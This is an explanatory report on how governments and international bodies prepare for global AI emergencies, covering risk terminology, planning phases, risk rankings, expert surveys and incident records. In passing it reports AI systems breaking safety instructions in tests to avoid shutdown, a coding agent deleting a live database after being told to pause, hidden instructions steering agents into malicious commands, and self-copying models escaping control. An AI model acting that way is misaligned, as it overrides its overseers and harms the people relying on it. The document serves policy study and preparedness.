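# Preparing to respond to global AI risks: how responses are identified, planned and funded

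## What preparing for a global AI emergency involves

Preparedness for global AI risks is the work that governments, international bodies and companies do in advance so that they can act in an emergency. A global AI risk is a possible harm from artificial intelligence that crosses borders and that no government can manage alone. Most of the worry is about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time and the systems that people build on them.

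Preparedness involves having people on call, the legal power to act and money in reserve, and practising how to use them. It differs from risk assessment, which estimates how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. A government can assess a risk very well and still lack the people, powers and money to respond to it.

For AI, this work is at an early stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, examined the public arrangements of 24 countries. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also weak. The study relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so a country with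 good but secret plans would look less prepared than it is.

### Hazard, risk, incident, emergency, crisis

Suppose a criminal group rents access to a frontier model and sets it up as an agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. The agent finds a flaw in software that many hospitals use for patient records, writes code to exploit it, and rewrites the code whenever a defender blocks it. Within two days, hospitals in three countries cannot open their records.

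Most of the vocabulary for such an event comes from disaster management, where a United Nations working group agreed on a set of terms in 2016. It defined a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Here the hazard is what the criminals do with the model. The flaw in the software is a vulnerability, and the hospitals that run it are the exposure.

Risk is the loss that might follow over some period. The UN list treats it as a function of four things:

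risk = f(hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity)

Capacity means the staff, money, skills and legal powers that an institution actually has. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also sets AI standards, uses a shorter formula in its article *Name it to tame it*, in which risk depends on the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Both formulas are reasonable, but the longer one is more useful to planners. A health ministry can do little about the number of criminals, but it can get the flaw patched, avoid putting every hospital on the same software, and train staff to work on paper for a week.

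An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's definition, which lists four kinds of harm: to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, and to property, communities or the environment. The locked records clearly qualify. If a security team had caught the code before it locked anything, the OECD would call the event an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. An emergency planner who learned the word from the UN list would use "hazard" to mean the underlying danger, so two agencies could easily misread each other's reports.

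Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident and, above it, an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Disruption to infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. A five-day hospital shutdown that ends with every record restored would therefore not qualify as infrastructure disruption, though it would still count as a serious incident if a patient died or if the harm to communities was serious enough. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, so the same attack could be serious in one country but not in another.

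"Emergency" is a looser term. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, from the UN's disaster office, notes that people sometimes use it interchangeably with "disaster", but that it also covers events that do not seriously disrupt a society. Forus, a network of civil-society organisations, describes an emergency as an event that institutions recognise as needing an immediate response, and adds that in many countries a large enough shock triggers emergency legislation. On the first morning, each of the three health ministries may see only an IT fault. On this view, the emergency starts when one of them recognises it as more than that.

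The UN list has no entry for "crisis". In ordinary use, the word means a period when leaders must make major decisions quickly without understanding what is happening. The hospital emergency becomes a crisis when ministers must decide whether to ask a cloud company to shut down thousands of machines before they can tell whether criminals, a foreign state or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions is behind the attack. Who is behind it also matters legally, because the UN definition of a hazard excludes armed conflict, which falls under international humanitarian law. Arrangements for disasters may therefore not fit an attack by another country's military.

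### The phases of emergency management

Emergency managers divide their work into prevention, mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. The UN definitions apply to the hospital attack without much strain.

Prevention aims to avoid the harm altogether. The model's developer blocks requests to write attack code, or the software company fixes the flaw first. Mitigation makes the harm smaller when it does come: hospitals keep offline copies of their records and separate their networks so that one infected machine does not bring down the rest. (Climate policy uses "mitigation" for cutting emissions, and AI companies often use it for any safeguard at all, including ones that a disaster planner would call prevention.)

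Preparedness is the knowledge and capacities that let people anticipate, respond to and recover from emergencies. It includes contingency plans, stockpiles, arrangements for coordination and public information, and training exercises. According to the United Nations, formal institutional, legal and budgetary capacities must support these measures.

Response is what people do just before, during and just after the event. Hospitals disconnect machines and divert ambulances, and the developer suspends the group's account. During recovery, the hospitals restore their records and work through the postponed operations, ideally becoming harder to attack than before.

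In practice the phases overlap. Patching hospital computers in a fourth country before the code reaches it is prevention, even though doctors in the first country are already working with pen and paper. According to the UN list, the line between response and recovery is not clear-cut either.

The argument for spending on preparedness rests on what disaster managers call residual risk, the risk that remains after effective measures are in place. Some attacks will get through, and someone has to respond to them. The argument is strong for the hospital case but weaker for harms that leave responders few options. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), discusses loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct or stop an AI system. Switching such a system off could be hard if it were deeply embedded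 in financial markets, or could copy itself faster than its operators could act. For risks like that, preparation has to start much earlier, and more of the effort has to go into prevention.

### Why one government may not be enough

In the hospital attack, the model's developer is in country A, the agent runs on rented cloud machines in country B, and the hospitals are in countries C, D and E. Nobody yet knows where the criminals are.

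Country C can disconnect its hospitals and send in its own cyber team, but it has no direct authority to make the developer in A close the account or the cloud company in B preserve its logs. Country A may have that authority over the developer, but its own patients are unharmed and it may not have heard about the attack. To the cloud company in B, the group looks like an ordinary paying customer. If the group is running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer has no account to close, and the machines in B become the best place to stop the agent.

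Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that local or national authorities can manage many AI issues, but argue that some have such large cross-border effects that one government cannot handle them "effectively or legitimately". They therefore argue for a treaty. C faces both problems, since it cannot stop the attack effectively on its own and its citizens have no say over the rules that A sets for the developer. Most countries are in C's position. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, observed in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries, the United States and China.

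A harm that occurs in many countries does not always need many governments to deal with it. The Future Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for shared incident reporting, early warning and coordinated response, describes the severe risks of powerful AI as inherently transnational, and lists children's safety among them, along with offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. But a country can do a good deal to protect children from a chatbot within its own market. A more useful test than the number of countries affected is whether limiting the harm requires a step that the affected government cannot take itself.

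That can happen for two reasons. The power to act may lie abroad, as with the account in A and the logs in B, in which case the country needs agreements about orders and evidence. Or the country may have the legal power it needs but run out of specialists, in which case it needs arrangements to borrow people and equipment. A country that has prepared for only one of these problems may face the other.

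The developer could close the account worldwide within minutes, with no government involved, and this will often be the fastest remedy. But someone has to alert the developer first, and the developer has to believe them.

### The main actors

Several international bodies, most of them new, now work on some part of this preparation. Two belong to the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the panel, told UN News before the Dialogue's July 2026 session in Geneva that the world lacks the right governance tools, both nationally and internationally. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that no country could deal with the technology alone and asked whether the UN's members would act.

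Representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to sign the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO was still preparing for full operation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 members as of August, which include neither the United States nor any EU country. WAICO's aims include reducing risks, but emergency response is not among its three work priorities, which are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN.

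| Actor | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | Active; issued a report in mid-2026 | Evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, open to every government |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN) | Active; Estonia and El Salvador provide the co-chairs | A forum in which states and others discuss common rules |
| OECD | Active; runs the AI Incidents Monitor | Shared definitions and a running record of incidents |
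| International AI Safety Report | Second edition appeared in February 2026; Yoshua Bengio chairs it | A review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes; changed its name in December 2025 | Common methods by which government institutes test models |
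| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members; not yet fully operating | Training, joint research and access to AI for developing countries |
| European Union | Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 | Duties on developers to report serious incidents; legal power over models on the EU market |
| National emergency bodies | Long established; their role in AI varies by country | Civil protection, police, fire and cyber teams that run the response on the ground |
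| AI companies | The leading developers are mostly in the United States and China | Control of accounts and models, usage logs, technical knowledge |
| Funders | Governments, development banks, insurers, foundations | Reserve funds, emergency credit, insurance and research grants |

During the hospital attack, the most useful organisations in the table would be the national bodies, the companies and, for models on its market, the EU, because they can give orders or shut systems down. The other international bodies mostly supply knowledge, definitions and places to meet, which help a lot beforehand but less during an attack. The OECD's monitor draws on public sources, so it would miss an attack that the hospitals did not disclose.

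### The order of the work

Preparation breaks down into eight tasks, each of which produces something that the next one needs.

1. Planners list the risks and compare them. Estimates of likelihood help with this, though they are often too uncertain to settle priorities. The list has to describe each emergency concretely enough for someone to ask what would stop it.
2. For each risk, they work out the response capabilities they would need. A response capability is a specific thing that a responder can do to a specific target, such as suspending one group's access to a model or restoring a hospital's records within 48 hours. This gives a list of needs, with no names against them yet.
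3. They catalogue candidate responses, meaning measures that someone has proposed but nobody has yet decided to adopt. Each entry records who could carry out the measure, how fast, and with what side effects. Setting the catalogue against the list of needs exposes the needs that nothing meets.
4. They set triggers, conditions fixed in advance that start a stated action. If the same attack code turns up in hospitals in two countries within a day, for instance, both governments call the developer. Some triggers start an escalation, which passes the incident to a higher level, such as from a company to a government.
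5. They write plans that attach offices, deputies and legal powers to the chosen responses and triggers. Writing them also reveals which steps depend on somebody abroad.
6. Governments negotiate agreements to cover those steps. B promises to have logs preserved when C asks, and D promises to lend specialists.
7. They draw up a budget for everything so far. Part of it may be contingent finance, money that they arrange in advance and pay out only when a trigger is met.
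8. They test the arrangements in exercises and record what failed.

Governments will not follow this order exactly. Under UN guidance, a disaster plan should specify responsibilities, a time frame and sources of funding, so governments have to develop the plan and the budget together. A small country may want to know what its neighbours will offer before it writes a plan. Starting with the plan is riskier, because planners may assign a task that nobody can perform, such as closing an account on a model that has no accounts.

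The test results are then used to fix whichever earlier step was at fault. If B's duty officer finds during an exercise that no law lets her order the cloud company to keep its logs, then B has promised C something it cannot deliver, and B's parliament may have to change the law.

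## Why a ranking of risks is not a response plan

Governments usually approach the first of those eight tasks, listing and comparing risks, by giving each risk a score. The standard score is the product of two numbers:

risk = likelihood × severity

Officials score each risk by multiplying its probability by the damage it would do, then prepare for the risks with the highest scores. A flood that has a 10% chance of happening this year and would do £100 million of damage scores £10 million. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "predict-then-act" and argues that government preparations for AI generally follow it.

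If an attack like the one on the hospitals tops a health ministry's list of risks, the ministry knows what to worry about most. It still doesn't know who should phone the model's developer, whether anyone has the authority to order a cloud company to stop the machines, how long that would take, or whose budget would pay for the specialists. Preparing means answering these questions, and most of them can be asked without estimating how likely the attack is. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Imagining this is enough to start asking who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need.

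The score also leaves out how much a given measure would help. A government may be able to do little about the top risk, but it may be able to fix one halfway down the list cheaply.

### Influenza at the top of the list

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk assessments from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the public inquiry's account of how well the country had prepared. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. It put deaths in a "reasonable worst case", meaning a challenging but still plausible version of the emergency, at 750,000. (Multiplying these two figures would overstate the risk, since 3% was the chance of any flu pandemic and most would be milder than the worst case.)

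Besides pandemic flu, the assessments had only one scenario for human infectious disease, which officials based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. In the 2019 edition, the flu scenario involved 820,000 deaths and 32.8 million people ill, while the other involved 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties. No scenario on the list covered a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely as pandemic flu. The Inquiry concluded that the government could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, given its recent experience of SARS and MERS.

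The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, though officials meant it to be flexible enough for other diseases. Planners largely assumed that mass illness was inevitable and prepared to cope with it, giving little thought to stopping the spread. One official whose job included pandemic preparedness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her. The risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

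It was also unclear who could act. The health department was responsible for preparing for pandemics, but it could not decide alone on health checks at the border, which would have needed the Home Office, or on financial support for businesses, which would have needed the Treasury. The government had abolished the ministerial subcommittee that oversaw pandemic preparation. Officials had also not fully assessed the harm that emergency measures might do. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

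The ranking was only partly to blame for the UK's poor preparation for Covid-19. It had a pandemic at the top before Covid-19 arrived. Experts across the Western world had agreed that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry still considers it the greatest pandemic risk. The Inquiry's chair said in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", but the country also had no proper plan to stop a severe flu from spreading. The more serious faults were the reliance on a single scenario and the weak link between the list and the people, equipment and powers that a response would need.

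Other reviewers had noticed parts of the problem earlier. In her 2010 review of the swine flu response, Deirdre Hine recorded unease that people might read the reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only "variably" for preventing them. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method in 2021 and recommended several scenarios for each risk. It also advised against setting priorities mainly by likelihood, because officials cannot estimate it with much confidence for every risk. The Inquiry agreed on both points.

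### Do the two-year horizon and the 1-in-100,000 floor still apply?

Some risks never reach the list. The UK's public risk register comes from a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues write that this assessment excludes emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. If so, it could miss the kind of new and uncertain danger that AI may bring.

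To include an event in the UK's 2019 risk assessment, the method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required a "credible possibility" that it would occur within two years. This generally meant at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. Deliberate attacks could also qualify if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry them out and that the UK was vulnerable. An attack by a criminal group with a powerful AI model might therefore have been included without anyone estimating its probability. The 2014 and 2016 assessments had used a minimum of 1 in 20,000 over five years, almost the same yearly rate.

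The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps the two-year horizon for malicious risks, because they change faster, but uses five years for accidents and natural hazards. The likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000 is harder to check because the guide's lowest band, "<0.2%", has no lower limit, although officials still leave out "highly unlikely extremes" when they choose a reasonable worst case. The figure is therefore safe to quote for 2019, but not as the current rule.

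For AI, the way the government classifies risks probably matters more than the likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000 a year. Some forecasts put severe AI risks well above that floor, as Mengesha and colleagues note. But the UK separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which do damage over many years, and it counts AI as chronic. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks and is separate from the main register.

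Despite the separation, emergency planning still covers some AI risks, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse. The hospital attack could therefore be included under cyber attacks, but a model that its own developer cannot switch off fits less clearly under any acute risk.

The government has changed its approach to pandemics since Covid-19. The 2026 register includes a "disease X" caused by an unknown pathogen, with a 5–25% likelihood and the highest impact score. According to the guide, the UK also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services. In its June 2025 update to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) said it had reformed the assessment extensively but accepted that it had to go further.

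### When nobody knows the odds

Britain could count past flu pandemics, but many AI emergencies have few or no precedents to count. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk, where people can estimate likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. For instance, we may know that an AI system can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks there will be or how much damage they will do. Tests do not resolve this uncertainty, because models do not always behave in use as they did in the laboratory.

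Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how actions lead to outcomes. Much of AI policy seems to face this kind of uncertainty. According to Mengesha and colleagues, expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments will probably have to make difficult decisions before they understand the risks clearly, but waiting for better evidence could leave society vulnerable. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public bodies should not base their policy on any single forecast of AI progress up to 2030.

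### A worked example

In this invented example, a government faces three possible emergencies, A, B and C. It can afford one of two measures, which cost the same. Measure X removes 60% of the loss from A and does nothing about the others. Measure Y removes 20% of the loss from all three. Losses are in millions of pounds.

| Emergency | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | X saves per year | Y saves per year |
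|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10% | 100 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 20 | 6 | 4 |

A comes top of the ranking, and X, the measure aimed at A, saves more. So far the standard method works well.

But now suppose that the chance of C is really 1%. C's expected loss rises from 5 to 50, and Y saves 13 a year while X still saves 6. To find the point at which the choice changes, call C's yearly chance *p*. Then:

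Y's saving = 20% × (10 + 5 + 5,000*p*) = 3 + 1,000*p*

This equals X's saving of 6 when *p* is 0.003, or 0.3%. Below that the government should buy X, and above it Y.

Experts would struggle to tell 0.1% from 0.3% for an event that has never happened. Even the UK's likelihood bands would not always be fine enough. One covers a 1% to 5% chance over five years, or roughly 0.2% to 1% a year, so officials could put C in the correct band and still not know which measure to buy.

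The government could also choose by comparing how much it might regret each measure. Regret here means the extra loss it suffers because it did not buy the better measure for the emergency that happened.

| What happens | Loss with X | Loss with Y | Regret from choosing X | Regret from choosing Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

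The greatest regret from choosing X is 1,000, and from choosing Y it is 40, so a government that wants to minimize its greatest regret chooses Y. To make this choice, it needs to know the losses and how well the measures work, but not any probabilities.

### The case for using odds anyway

That last feature is also the rule's flaw. The rule would favour Y just as strongly if C had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If the original estimate of 0.1% is right, a government that chooses Y gives up an average saving of 2 a year, and it may have to explain this to people who suffer from A every decade or so.

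Governments have limited budgets, so they have to weigh risks against each other in some way. Katharine Hammond, who ran the UK's civil emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her team "did not realistically have the capacity". This is a serious objection to broader planning, even after Covid-19, because a government that tries to prepare for far more emergencies than its staff can handle may end up with plans it can't carry out.

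Risks can, however, be prioritised without numerical odds. Qiao and colleagues also start from limited resources, but they compare risks by urgency and potential consequences, using judgement and no numerical thresholds. Urgency depends on whether the harm is already happening, how fast it could spread and how long responders would have to intervene. For AI risks, making these judgements is easier than estimating a yearly probability, though two ministries could well reach different answers.

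Leaving the scenarios unweighted does not solve the problem, because planners then count A, B and C equally even though they estimate that A is a hundred times more likely than C. Mengesha and colleagues, whose own method leaves scenarios unweighted, accept that the mix of scenarios then becomes the weighting. They cite the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government used in the 2000s. Twelve involved terrorism, which tilted the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

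Worst-case rules have a similar weakness, because the answer depends on which worst cases the planner thinks of. Suppose the planner adds a bigger version of A, with a loss of 3,000, and X still removes 60% of it. X would leave a loss of 1,200 and Y a loss of 2,400. The greatest regret from choosing Y is now 1,200, compared with 1,000 for X, so the choice switches from Y to X even though only the planner's list has changed.

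Both methods require judgement, but the 0.3% threshold makes the judgement easier. Experts who cannot give a probability for C may still be able to say whether it is above or below 0.3%. If they all say it is far below, the government can buy X with some confidence. If they are split, regret seems a reasonable way to decide, provided the planners have looked hard for emergencies in which their preferred measure would do badly.

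### What the Mila guide proposes

A third approach is to look for measures that are worth having under many different estimates. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Its advice is that governments should not focus only on predicting probabilities and impacts. They should also make society more resilient, in three ways:

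- reduce vulnerabilities
- limit how far harm can spread
- keep the ability to adapt as knowledge improves

In the hospital case, patching software and separating networks would serve the first two aims. A health ministry could keep the ability to adapt by avoiding a ten-year contract that ties every hospital to one supplier.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which AI systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It urged governments to add measures that help society avoid, defend against and remedy harm from AI.

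Many such measures are attractive because their value depends little on the forecast. Offline copies of patient records help if criminals attack, with or without AI, and if somebody deletes the database by mistake, so a ministry can justify buying them without settling any argument about the future of AI.

But general resilience has limits. Backups do nothing to stop a model that is copying itself between data centres. Someone would need the authority and technical means to shut machines down. The three aims also do not settle which vulnerability to fix first, or who should fix it. The UK's 2019 method already used representative scenarios to plan for shared consequences, yet the country went into Covid-19 with a flu scenario standing in for every pandemic. Planners have to check their general measures against very different emergencies, which is why Mengesha and colleagues propose comparing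 responders' capabilities with the demands of a deliberately varied set of scenarios.

### What risk assessment is still for

Planners still need risk assessment. They cannot reduce a vulnerability they have not identified, and where good records exist, as for floods, probability estimates are well worth using. Even a rough estimate can show that a danger is too small to justify an expensive measure.

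Assessors can also estimate losses when they cannot estimate likelihoods. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Assessors could enter the resulting loss estimates directly into a table of regrets, even without agreed odds.

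The Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that officials identify a risk, build the capabilities to prevent or respond to it, and then recalculate the risk based on what the country can actually do. The Inquiry argues that if the UK had been able to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale, a pandemic would probably have done less harm, and the risk would have been lower to begin with. Similarly, a health ministry should lower its estimate of the damage from an attack if it has shown that it can restore its hospitals' records in two days, but not if it has only written down that it can.

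## Identifying and ranking global AI risks

International bodies have four main ways to identify and rank AI risks. They can ask scientists to review the research, ask experts to estimate probabilities, count past incidents, or survey people about every kind of global risk at once. The resulting lists look alike but measure different things, so planners need to know which method produced each list.

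### Reviews of the research

The best-known review is the *International AI Safety Report*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full control over the content and made no specific policy recommendations.

One way to group AI risks is by where the harm comes from. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, arise from the way whole societies use AI.

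The evidence is much better for some AI risks than for others. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, whereas much of the evidence on biological weapons comes from tests of AI models. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. On loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

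The UN's 40-member scientific panel covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, from everyday harms to possible catastrophes, in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report cites an estimate that abusers have turned pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. Attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. The panel also found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems broke safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

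The panel acknowledges gaps in its knowledge. It concluded that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use a biological weapon, but that the extent of this risk remains poorly understood. Most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

The panel does not cover military AI, because the General Assembly resolution that created it limits it to non-military matters. Qiao and colleagues also left military uses out of their study for the World Internet Conference. A government that built its list of risks from these two sources would omit risks such as a military clash that began when an AI system misread a radar signal.

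Neither the Safety Report nor the panel's report ranks its risks by importance. That is reasonable for a scientific review, but a ministry that can fund only three projects needs another source for its priorities.

### What 272 experts said

One way to rank AI risks is to ask experts for numerical judgments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The anonymity is meant to stop experts from simply following the most famous participant.

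In the study, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 types of risk. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 completed all three rounds. Except on a question about their top three concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

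For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The researchers then calculated an average severity. An expert who gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would have an average of:

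(0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.15

Experts did this twice. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new AI safeguards, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
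|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Even with pragmatic mitigations, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

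The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. An average also doesn't show how likely an expert thinks each level of harm is. An expert who is certain that harm will be "substantial" gives an average of 3, and so does one who thinks there is a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, but a planner would treat the two forecasts very differently. In the study, AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) is outside the top five by average severity. But its estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% with mitigations, so it must have been about 17% without them, well above the figure for false information.

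The "21% chance of catastrophe" also includes events that kill fewer than a million people, such as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Treating a $100 billion loss as equivalent to a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per life, far less than rich countries use when they decide whether to make a road safer. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

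Readers also cannot simply combine the figures, because the risks are surely not independent. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap so much that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could belong to both. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but the experts never estimated this combined chance.

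The probabilities may well be too high. People worried about AI are probably more likely to join a study of AI risk, and these experts rated the areas they specialise in. Earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the definitions of catastrophe they used were much stricter (800 million deaths in one case), so their estimates don't settle whether the experts' probabilities are too high.

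The study is more useful as a shortlist of risks than as an estimate of their probabilities. Experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing the risks, and companies that supply computing power and data comparatively little. That may be fair for prevention, but in the hospital attack, the cloud company would be best placed to stop the agent if the criminals were using an open-weight model.

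### Why incident counts mislead

Incident records avoid guesswork because they cover incidents that people have reported. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories, which software classifies and groups into events. Volunteers submit reports to the public AI Incident Database, and editors check them.

The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, according to Qiao and colleagues. It passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 6,900 a year. AI harm probably is growing, but these figures cannot show how fast. Leaving aside duplicates and sorting errors, the count is the product of two numbers:

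recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that gets reported

Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen one year and the press reports 20% of them, which gives 200 records. The next year only 900 happen, but newspapers have hired AI correspondents and now report 35%. The number of records rises by 58%, to 315, even though incidents fell by 10%.

The reported share also differs between types of harm. A fake video of a presidential candidate is public, and rival campaigns have good reason to complain about it. A company that loses money to a cloned voice may prefer to keep quiet. A bank may not know that the malware on its network came from an AI model. Harm in a country with few technology reporters, or in a language the software handles badly, is more likely to go unrecorded. A near miss inside an AI company usually becomes public only if the company discloses it. *How the global community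 can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, concluded that the OECD's tracker and the AI Incident Database "undoubtedly just scratch the surface".

A count also gives every record the same weight, so a crude deepfake adds as much to the OECD's total as a hospital shutdown. That total includes hazards that harmed nobody.

Reporting laws should make it easier to measure how often AI systems cause harm. The EU's AI Act, for instance, will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Until such reports build up, incident records are better for studying how things go wrong than for measuring how often. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The platform's operator responded by separating development databases from live ones.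 Other companies can learn from this case without knowing how common such cases are.

### AI beside other global risks

Finance ministries also have to compare AI with floods, wars and pandemics. General risk surveys are one attempt at this comparison. The World Economic Forum asks more than a thousand experts and leaders to rate the severity of about 30 risks over the next two years and the next ten. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years.

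The UN's *Global Risk Report*, published in July 2025, drew on more than 1,100 respondents in 136 countries. Respondents judged how important each risk was and how ready international institutions were for it, and the readiness judgments should be useful to planners.

These surveys are a good guide to what leaders worry about, but most of the respondents are not AI specialists. The surveys also spread AI risks across several categories. The hospital attack would probably come under cyber insecurity, and a fake video under misinformation, so a low rank for "adverse outcomes of AI" does not mean respondents think AI will do little harm.

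### Where the methods agree and clash

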